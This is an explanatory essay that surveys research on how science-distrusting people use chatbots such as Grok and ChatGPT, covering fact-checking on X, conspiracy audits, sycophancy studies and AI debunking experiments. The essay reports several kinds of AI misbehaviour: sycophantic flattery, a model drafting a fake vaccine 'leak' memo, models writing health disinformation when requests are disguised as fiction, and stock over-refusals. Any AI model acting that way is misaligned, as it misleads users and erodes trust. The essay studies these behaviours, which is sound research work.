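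Much of the paper's appeal came from listing an AI as lead author, which made it look impartial. A sympathetic newsletter, *AI-Led Study Says Natural Drivers Dominate Climate Variability*, told its readers, "And, get this. The lead author is an AI program!"

But the human authors had plenty of influence over the result. Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* reports that, according to the paper, Grok "wrote the entire manuscript" and the co-authors "played a crucial role in guiding its development". If they guided Grok towards their own view, its agreement adds little support for that view. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* found it very unclear how much of the analysis came from the people rather than the model. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher quoted by CEDMO, a European fact-checking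 network, pointed out that anyone could say "I didn't write this, the AI did, so this is unbiased" without evidence.

Some critics went further and dismissed the paper on the grounds that language models cannot reason. That objection has become less convincing, and the paper can be criticized without it, because a model that reasons well can still build a one-sided case if its users ask for one.

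Two days after the paper appeared, Grok's account on X posted, "I didn't write the paper; my name was used without my involvement," and called the work "scientifically unsound". Opponents of the paper welcomed the post, but it is poor evidence too, because Grok was answering questions from users on X and presumably had no record of its sessions with the authors. The authors then demanded that the news agency AFP retract a critical article. Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate* presents their letter, which defends the paper, as coming from Grok as well.

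Cohler had not always trusted AI. Freethought Blogs' *If you thought they could lie fast before* (2025) notes that he had earlier written a work subtitled "How AI systems are designed to mislead". Perhaps he trusted a chatbot's answers only after he had argued with it.

Sellers of remedies have also used AI's prestige to market their products. During the 2025 Texas measles outbreak, anti-vaccine activists promoted products that supposedly prevented the disease, some of them "purportedly powered by artificial intelligence", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Leveraging RFK, Jr. vaccine disinformation, anti-vaccine grifters blame measles on bioweapons*. They did so in a webinar hosted by Mikki Willis, who made the *Plandemic* films. Even if an AI had designed the products, buyers would still need a trial showing that people who took them caught measles less often.

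Amateur physicists use chatbots for longer projects. On forums such as Reddit's r/LLMPhysics, people post theories they developed with a chatbot, often with equations and technical terms. These theories can look convincing to a layperson even when they are wrong. A chatbot will discuss an amateur's ideas for hours when no professor or journal editor will.

Other forum members disagree about what to do with this material. In the Space.com forum thread *Can LLM's theories be banned?*, one user accepts that chatbots help to summarise, compare and explain existing theories, but complains that people mostly use them to turn bad ideas into more bad ideas. A moderator replies that chatbots should stay, and that moderators already remove some of what the tools produce.

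The amateurs have a reasonable case for using chatbots. *We are in the era of Science Slop*, by a physicist, reports that most of the author's colleagues use language models regularly, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited GPT-5 with an insight in a proof. The physicist also fears that a flood of worthless papers will bury good ones, and suggests that mathematicians took up AI early partly because proof-checking software lets them confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. Such software can't check an amateur's theory of gravity, which has to be tested by experiment.

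*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* says that amateurs should state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it false, register their prediction publicly and then run the experiment. The prediction should also differ from those of existing theories. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's praise, because a false theory would probably have failed the test.

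### Arguing for a concession

When a chatbot's answer contradicts their views, some users assume it is hiding the truth and keep questioning it. A typical result is an August 2024 headline on the blog Fluoride Information, "Google AI admits the truth about the COVID vaccines". The word "admits" implies that the chatbot already knew the truth and the user forced it out. But a chatbot can generate arguments for either side, so further questions may just produce the opposite case.

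An episode from early 2025 shows how little effort this can take. Vaccine opponents complained that Grok had said it would vaccinate everyone eligible against COVID-19. Huggins's *‘Really is the best AI’* reports that one of Grok's right-wing fans advised them to "Always ask grok to be more truthful and less woke and to look deeper". He easily got the opposite answer on COVID vaccines. By including "less woke" in a request for honesty, he indicated to the model which answer he would count as honest.

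People other than those who distrust science have the same habit. In the same weeks, left-wing users posted Grok's harsh remarks about Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's maker. One thanked Grok "for being honest" after it named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

Some users cross-examine chatbots more carefully. Dissident Voice's *How Often Do AI’s Lie and Censor?* (2025) describes a query that Grok had refused to answer for another user. The writer repeated it word for word, got the same refusal, and then tried it on ChatGPT, which answered it. This sensible test showed that the two assistants handled the same words differently. The writer then questioned Grok about censorship, "going around and around" until it acknowledged the refusal. Grok called it "an isolated instance" and suggested that a safety filter or a glitch might be to blame. These answers are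 much weaker evidence, because a model generally cannot inspect the filters around it.

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 41,735 English-language interactions on X from August to November 2025 and found little sycophancy in Grok's arguments with users. Grok often defended its answer with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". It sometimes apologised and changed position, for instance when it had relied on a source it came to treat as biased. Such a concession can be informative if the user has pointed to something others can check, but if the user has only repeated the demand, it mostly shows how much repetition it takes to change the model's answer.

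### Grok as referee

X users can tag Grok under any post and ask "is this true?", and the reply appears in the thread. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests made from February to September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot that answers on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and most concerned posts about politics, economics and current events. Studies that classified smaller samples by purpose found higher shares. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 17.8% of 169,137 prompts to Grok in spring 2025 asked it to verify something. Mei and colleagues found that 21.7% of interactions were for fact-checking, 18.9% sought support for the user's argument and 13.5% were debates with Grok itself. These categories overlap, since a user can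 want both a fact-check and support for an argument.

*@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people did in earlier research. These findings are about party affiliation, which is a poor guide to who distrusts science.

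Grok's verdicts are useful but unreliable. In a sample of 100 posts, they matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Perplexity. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so no chatbot could have matched all of them. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study, which covers 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

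Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. A user who dislikes one chatbot's verdict therefore has a fair chance of getting a different one from the other. The Quint describes such a case in India, where someone defended a post about schooling with a favourable reply from Grok, and another user then asked Perplexity.

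Fast-moving news is especially difficult for Grok to fact-check. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts on the conflict. Users also often cannot tell how Grok reached a verdict, which leaves people who already distrust official sources with little to check. Wack and Warren looked at requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

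Most of these rulings reach few people. Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after two days. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, estimate that Grok's posts draw 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people in the same conversation. The rulings may matter mainly to the person who asked for them and the person they are arguing with.

### When Grok rules against its own side

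Grok's maker promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so its corrections surprised some of its natural supporters. Gizmodo describes Trump supporters who were disappointed that it would not confirm their beliefs. AlterNet's *'Fake news and propaganda'* reports that after a Grok reply mentioned Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene's support for conspiracy theories such as QAnon, she wrote that "The judgement seat belongs to GOD, not you a non-human AI platform".

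Mei and colleagues saw the same reaction among ordinary users. Some argued with Grok at length, while others attacked it as a stooge of Musk, the left or the mainstream media, often because it had tried to dispel a conspiracy theory. Once users decide that the mainstream media control Grok, they take its next correction as further proof. Users of the QAnon board had avoided this conflict by preferring ChatGPT.

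Users who ask a chatbot to settle disputes have one good reason to be suspicious of its answers, because its owner can change it. In 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. According to The Independent, Elon Musk, whose company owns Grok, called this "objectively false", said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it".

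Two studies suggest that Grok can still help in an argument. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people made through Grok with 50 that they made directly. Personal attacks followed 72% of the direct corrections and none of those made through Grok. The sample was small and collected by hand, and the people who used Grok may have been calmer to begin with.

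In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So a chatbot's name can affect who accepts its fact-check, even if people who distrust institutions don't see chatbots as part of the establishment.

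### Ordinary questions and changed minds

Much of what distrustful people do with chatbots is ordinary research. Vaccine safety was among the ten most common topics in the conversations that Migliarini and colleagues collected, and they print one about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that vaccine opponents have long blamed for harm. The user asked about its side effects. Grok cited the CDC and replied that they were usually mild, but mentioned studies suggesting that the form of mercury in thimerosal might be more toxic in combination with another form, methylmercury. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and Grok said they do, mainly from eating fish. The user then asked whether the CDC is reliable. Grok answered that it had a strong record but was "not flawless", and that it had lost some trust through poor communication during the pandemic.

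None of these questions pushed Grok towards a particular answer, and each followed sensibly from the last. The transcript doesn't show whether the user was a worried parent, a committed opponent of vaccines or someone else. Some distrustful outlets also encourage caution. *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a leading climate-sceptic website, accuses chatbots of political falsehoods and urges readers to verify their output before trusting it. This is good advice if readers also check the answers they agree with.

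Asking Grok can correct unwarranted doubt as well as false belief. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. If those verdicts were roughly right, people who questioned a post were about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as a false one. Not all of them were sincerely in doubt, since the researchers' software classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these requests raised the share judged true only to 53.2%.

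Cases of a chatbot talking a committed believer out of a belief are much harder to find. The clearest change of mind on the QAnon board was that of the member who forgave Flynn, which brought the member closer to the movement. Beliefs did become more accurate in the X experiment, but its participants were a general sample of Americans. Published cases may understate how often chatbots change believers' minds, because people are more likely to post about winning an argument with a chatbot than about losing one. A journalist reading the message boards would miss a believer who quietly dropped a claim after a private conversation.

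## What mainstream assistants say about conspiracy theories

Researchers audit chatbots by posing as users. They ask an assistant the questions a doubter might ask, without telling it to persuade anyone, and grade the replies. This shows what an ordinary assistant tells people about a conspiracy theory. Researchers need experiments with real users to find out whether the replies change people's beliefs.

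### Four kinds of answer

Asked whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant can correct the claim, present both sides, refuse to discuss it or endorse it.

Mainstream assistants usually seem to correct conspiracy theories. Finnegan (2025) reports in *Vaccine information* that when Spanish researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, about an alleged link, it answered that there was "no credible scientific evidence" of one.

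Large studies have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and found none, so it is misleading for an assistant to present both sides by saying that many scientists see no link but others have raised concerns. Such an answer would suit a question on which the evidence is divided. But American official sources no longer agree. On 19 November 2025, the CDC rewrote a page on vaccine safety to assert that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. An assistant that searches the web could find that page alongside one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and accurately report that the two disagree. Unless it also described the studies, a parent might conclude that the science is evenly split.

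An assistant that refuses might only tell the parent to ask a doctor. That answer makes no false claim, but it is little use to a parent who has stopped trusting doctors, and she may suspect the assistant of hiding something. Refusing to write propaganda is different because the user has asked for a false text, not for information. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) found that in November 2025 ChatGPT and Claude wrote no health disinformation on request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini wrote some when the researchers disguised the request, for example as fiction.

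AlterAI endorsed the autism claim when Gorski simply asked about it. Mainstream assistants seem to need more prompting, such as a disguised request, a long conversation in which the user's suspicions build up, or an instruction to argue for the theory. Even the instruction may fail. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to follow it.

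### Seven chatbots and nine theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat systems between 30 October and 16 December 2024: Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, two versions of ChatGPT, and Grok in both its default mode and a joking "Fun Mode". Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores apply only to past versions.

The researchers wrote their questions for a "casually curious" persona. FitzGerald elsewhere describes this persona as someone who hears a friend mention the Kennedy assassination at a barbecue and asks a chatbot about it. Five of the theories were old: that aircraft spray harmful chemicals ("chemtrails"), that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy, that the US government was complicit in the 9/11 attacks, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and that a plot is replacing white populations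 (the "Great Replacement"). Four were in the news at the time: that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life was staged, and that Trump rigged the 2024 election.

The researchers asked between 5 and 15 questions about each theory. Some were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The researchers coded each reply for ten features, and a reply could have several. These included countering the theory with facts, pointing to reliable sources, expressing disapproval, avoiding taking a position, treating the theory as equal to established facts, and encouraging the user to look further into it.

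All seven systems tended to label the theories as conspiracy theories and answer them with facts. Perplexity did so most consistently and linked its statements to sources. It could also be stern, as when it answered a question about a plot behind the Trump shooting with "I must firmly correct a misconception in your query." Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly political ones, and suggested a Google search instead.

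Grok did worst, especially in Fun Mode. Asked whether Trump had rigged the election, it answered that "where there's smoke, there could be fire", or that it might just be burning toast. It also directed users to websites that promote 9/11 conspiracy theories. In its default mode, Grok countered the theories more often, but it sometimes suggested ways to explore a theory it had just debunked.

The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones, so leading questions did not produce worse answers. This suggests that an assistant may notice a false premise in a single question and correct it. The QAnon board's question about Flynn was harder to correct because it asked for possible motives rather than making a factual claim.

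The chatbots treated the Kennedy theories most gently. All of them presented both sides and were willing to speculate about the CIA or the Mafia. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this dangerous because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, so a seemingly harmless theory could lead to worse ones. But that correlation would also appear if a general tendency to believe in conspiracies caused both beliefs. The researchers also say many questions about the assassination remain open. In 1979, a congressional committee concluded that a conspiracy had probably killed Kennedy, largely because of a sound recording that experts later discredited. A chatbot that left this out would give a poorer account of the history.

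The researchers also coded strictly. One of their examples of presenting both sides is a ChatGPT reply that mentioned the CIA theory before naming Oswald, even though the reply then said there was no concrete evidence for the theory.

Assistants pushed back more firmly on theories that target minorities. Responses to claims about the Great Replacement and Haitian immigrants contained the most explicit disapproval, and even Fun Mode did not present both sides when a question alleged Israeli involvement in 9/11. The finding is plausible, but the researchers' coders agreed less on "disapproval" than on any other feature.

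FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies guard most carefully against output that would embarrass them, and racist output would embarrass them more than speculation about the Kennedy assassination. However, the researchers could not see the companies' rules, and the training text might explain the pattern equally well. Sixty years of books and forums treat the assassination as a mystery, while much of what people write about the Great Replacement condemns it. If companies do write safeguards one topic at a time, the safeguards will always lag behind new theories. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore propose training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial styles of questioning on any subject. This might also flag questions about a real plot, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study before journalists exposed it.

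### Newer models and health questions

Later tests generally find that chatbots correct falsehoods, though how often depends heavily on the questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

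Researchers have studied health topics more. In the Spanish study, researchers compared chatbots with search engines on common health questions and found the chatbots' answers more focused. In a tougher audit, covered in HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five topics, including vaccines and cancer, and two experts rated the replies. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) gave four chatbots a multiple-choice vaccination test based on a government website.

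| Source | When tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnegan, on the Spanish study | Published by July 2025 | Common health questions | 10–15% of answers inaccurate |
| HealthDay, on Tiller's audit | February 2025 | 50 questions on topics prone to misinformation | 49.6% of answers problematic, 19.6% highly so |
| Siebielec and Raciborski | March 2026 | 90 multiple-choice questions on vaccination | 86% (ChatGPT) to 98% (Gemini) correct |

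These figures come from different kinds of test, so they do not show that chatbots went from half wrong to nearly perfect in a year. Tiller's team wrote questions that would steer the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The audit also counted faults other than false statements. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* reports that many replies gave "false balance" between scientific and unscientific information, and that open-ended questions drew far more highly problematic replies than closed ones. A chatbot cannot give false balance when it only picks an answer on a multiple-choice test. Doubters' own questions are probably closer to Tiller's than to the test's, since they are likely to ask which vaccines are the riskiest rather than give the chatbot four options to choose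 from.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), by contrast, found that leading models endorsed myths about autism significantly more often than a sample of people did. The myths covered autism in general, including old ideas such as blaming it on parenting. A model that has learned to reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, which fact-checkers have answered thousands of times, may still repeat a myth that has drawn less attention.

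### Why training rewards agreement

A chatbot that is able to answer correctly can still soften its answer to suit the user. A 2024 paper by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, attributes this sycophancy partly to "human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Suppose a mother writes that her son became withdrawn after his MMR vaccine and that she is sure the vaccine caused it. One reply praises her instincts, while another explains that the signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get this vaccine. Raters comparing the two may like the warmer reply only slightly better.

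Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable replies can have a large effect on the chatbot. In a common training method, a second program learns to score replies so that the scores predict which ones raters prefer. The chatbot is then trained to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing from how it answered before. If raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, it scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In theory, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree about 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and companies also train their models to avoid flattering users.

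*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science*, measured sycophancy in 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51% of the cases where the human consensus did not. These findings concern personal conduct, and a model that sides with users about their behavior may still firmly reject the claim that the moon landings were faked.

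### What happens in a long conversation

Most audits test chatbots with one question at a time, but a believer may talk to a chatbot for hours. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Once the chatbot has treated a suspicion as reasonable, it is most likely to keep doing so.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues) tested ChatGPT by having another AI model play a troubled or suspicious user for 20 turns. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs and weather control, as well as signs of psychosis. Research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. In the ordinary chat window, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as its successor, ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5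 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

One vaccine conversation with ChatGPT-4o moved from cold storage to labels and barcodes, then to a "whistleblower memo" about tampered vials, which the chatbot proposed as fiction. After drafting the memo, the chatbot wrote that it "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and offered to add a fake official denial. No single step was an outright claim that vaccines are dangerous, so an audit of single questions would probably have missed the problem.

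As conversations went on, ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help more and more often. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most often at the fourth turn and less often afterwards, even as the simulated user was getting worse. These results come from few conversations, the graders agreed only moderately, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

Such results also go out of date quickly. When accessed through the developer interface, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025 and roughly the reverse in October, although its name had not changed. Results from an August audit would not have held for someone using it in October.

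### Effects on certainty and extremity

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views and others to one that challenged them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbot and thought it unbiased, but rated the challenging one as highly biased. So users who complain that an assistant is biased may sometimes be reacting to disagreement.

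The researchers also separated the effects of flattery and content. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but it was the one-sided facts that made attitudes more extreme. A polite, unflattering assistant could therefore have the same effect if it selected facts to suit the user, even if they were all true. For example, a chatbot could tell a parent who doubts vaccines that nobody has tested the whole childhood schedule in one randomised trial, that the US government compensates people for vaccine injuries, and that a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine in 1999. All of this is true, but she would become more suspicious without learning how rare serious injuries are or that safety monitoring caught the rotavirus problem.

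*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment with 557 people, adapted from a classic puzzle in which people have to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers going up by two" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits. If they only run tests of that kind, every test will fit and they will never find out that the rule is "rising numbers". The experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with ones that gave confirming or disconfirming feedback. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

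### Believing something together with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a false belief can take shape across a user and a chatbot, rather than simply passing from the chatbot to the user. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), published in *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2026, starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools and people one relies on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. If the notebook is wrong, what Otto remembers is wrong. Osler's argument applies when people rely on a chatbot in the same way to remember events or make sense of them.

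Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also answers. People check their sense of reality against other people, and a belief feels more real when someone else seems to share it. Osler calls the chatbot a "quasi-Other", which combines the authority of a reference work with the reassurance of a friend. It also tends to take the user's account as its starting point. When Osler imagines asking Claude how to recover an inheritance her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, the reply treats the vault as real and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer.

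Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a Replika companion chatbot that he was an assassin planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot affirmed his belief and told him his plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler extends the argument to someone convinced that an election was stolen, who could use a chatbot to work out how the fraud happened and who was behind it. A chatbot is available at once and already inclined to agree, so believers no longer have to find a community that shares their views.

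The argument shows how a shared false belief could develop, but not how often one does. Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking, and Replika is a companion app rather than an assistant built to answer questions. The argument is also weaker when extended to conspiracy theories. In Osler's view, companies will struggle to solve the problem because a chatbot cannot check what users say about their own lives. But chatbots are trained on a great deal of writing about vaccines and elections, and can often look up more, so Osler's point applies better to the personal part of a doubter's story. A chatbot can check whether studies link the MMR vaccine to autism, but it has to rely on a mother's account that her son changed the week after his injection.

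### Chatbots against web search

If sycophancy and errors dominated ordinary use, people who researched with a chatbot should learn less than people who searched the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,147 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and then rated all the statements again.

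Doing research with either chatbots or search made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the two methods worked about equally well. The estimated benefit of research was 0.26 in the study's statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Changes in trust in institutions, experts and the media were also similar in both groups. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes across both topics, and search users spent about 20.

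In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people told true statements from false ones, compared with GPT-4o used normally. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only short sessions in one country and left out models known for strong political bias. They also did not look separately at people who distrust science.

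Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar for decisions. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82.3% expected the AI to push participants apart.

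When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, people moved less towards each other, though no further apart than people who had no AI. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the preference that Rathje and colleagues found, if people like an agreeable assistant better than a hostile one but soon tire of a fawning one.

### How both findings can hold

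In their experiments, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones, while Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme and certain people's opinions were. The parent who heard only the unfavorable facts about vaccines would get better at telling true statements from false ones and would also become more extreme.

Rathje and colleagues found their effects with chatbots instructed to validate users or disagree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in that study had no effect on attitudes. An ordinary assistant leans towards the user's view but still mentions things she had not considered, which may offset the flattery. The users' purpose may matter too, because someone told to research a topic will ask for facts, while someone invited to discuss her opinion gives the chatbot an opinion to agree with.

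Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a chatbot to side with them discount its praise but keep the information. If so, sycophancy does harm when users do not recognise it or when there is more of it than they are used to. As this account predicts, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning. But participants in the Rathje experiments regarded the flattering chatbot as unbiased, which suggests that many people do not notice flattery about their politics.

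Averages can also hide harm to the people Osler worries about. If a chatbot gave 99 users slightly more accurate beliefs and drew one into a delusion, a trial would show a small benefit. Chail talked to his chatbot for weeks, while a volunteer who spends 18 minutes on two assigned topics is unlikely to form the kind of attachment Osler describes.

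## Experiments in which AI argues against a conspiracy theory

In a debunking dialogue, researchers give a model one person's stated reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and instruct it to change that person's mind, whereas an ordinary assistant usually just answers questions. These dialogues can test whether people keep believing a theory because it meets their needs or because nobody has answered their particular reasons.

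Earlier work gave little reason for optimism. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed methods that did not use AI. About half were priming tasks, short exercises meant to put people in an analytical or resistant frame of mind. Ten of the 15 priming tasks changed beliefs significantly, but mostly by a small amount. These exercises do not address the evidence that a particular believer finds convincing.

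### The 2024 experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* on 13 September 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to answer that evidence directly. They used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, in two studies of American adults who take online surveys for money.

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, called their focal belief, and then the evidence or events that had persuaded them. The model summarized each theory in one sentence, which the participant rated on the 0–100 belief scale. The researchers excluded from their analysis participants who described no actual conspiracy theory, rated the summary below 50, or received an inaccurate summary.

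The participant then had a 60% chance of debating her theory with the model and a 40% chance of a control conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. For the debate, the model received her theory, her reasons and her rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" her to drop the belief. The model had no web access, and its replies were often hundreds of words long. She knew she was talking to an AI. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards she rated the same sentence again.

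The studies included control conversations because ratings can fall without any persuasion. Some people who rated a theory at 90 would have rated it at 80 on another day, so ratings will tend to fall the second time in a study that admits only people with high ratings. People who chatted about dogs and firefighters lowered their ratings by only 1% in the first study and 3% in the second.

Among people who debated their theory with an AI, belief fell by about 20%. In the 2024 analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. The second study changed the procedure slightly to check the result. Participants no longer began by rating a list of well-known theories, which might have suggested ideas to them, and they could not paste in text written by a chatbot. A smaller study used a survey supplier known for inattentive respondents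 and found a difference of 11 points.

Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first study again after 10 days and after two months. Belief had not risen significantly at either date. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, and they might have been the ones who had gone back to their theory. Even assuming that all of them had, the researchers estimated that the debate reduced belief by 12.7 points.

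The effect also extended to theories the participants had not discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Ratings of the theories they had initially believed fell by 9.4 points after a debate and by 3.3 after a control conversation. People who had debated their theory also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in its support did not fall significantly, though few had been willing beforehand. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone unfollowed an account.

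A model instructed to persuade could have changed people's minds by making things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in 11 example conversations, each about a different common kind of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. These conversations were only a small fraction of what the model wrote to about two thousand people. The check also didn't cover what the model left out, and the studies of sycophancy found that a selection of true facts can mislead.

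About 1% of participants named a plot that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to argue against these, but belief in them did not fall significantly, and the change in belief differed significantly from that for false theories. This result is reassuring, but it rests on perhaps two dozen people.

### What a fall of 20% means

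Suppose a participant rates her belief in a theory at 80. A 20% fall, or 16 points, would leave her at 64. The scale labels 75 "probably true" and 50 "uncertain", so she would move from slightly above "probably true" to roughly halfway between the two labels, and would still think the theory is more likely true than false.

The 20% figure is an average drop in belief, so it does not show how many believers gave up their theory. Five people who start at 80 will average 64 afterwards if each drops by 16 points, or if one drops to 0 and the other four do not move. The actual results fell between these two cases. In the 2024 analysis of the first study, 27% of those who debated their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Most believers still believed their theory after the conversation, but with less confidence.

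That change can still matter, because someone at 64 may hesitate before passing the theory on, or listen to the next objection. But the experiment did not show that AI "cures" a fifth of conspiracy theorists.

### The correction

Researchers had begun analyzing the study's public data by January 2025, when Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, called the study "a very important methodological advance" for research on corrections. In February 2026, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, awarded the study the Newcomb Cleveland Prize.

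In June 2026 the journal added an expression of concern to the paper, warning readers of possible problems while the editors looked into them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the analysis code inconsistently applied the paper's stated rules for screening participants, and that an error in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. Anyone who tried to reproduce the paper's numbers from the public files would have had trouble matching some of them.

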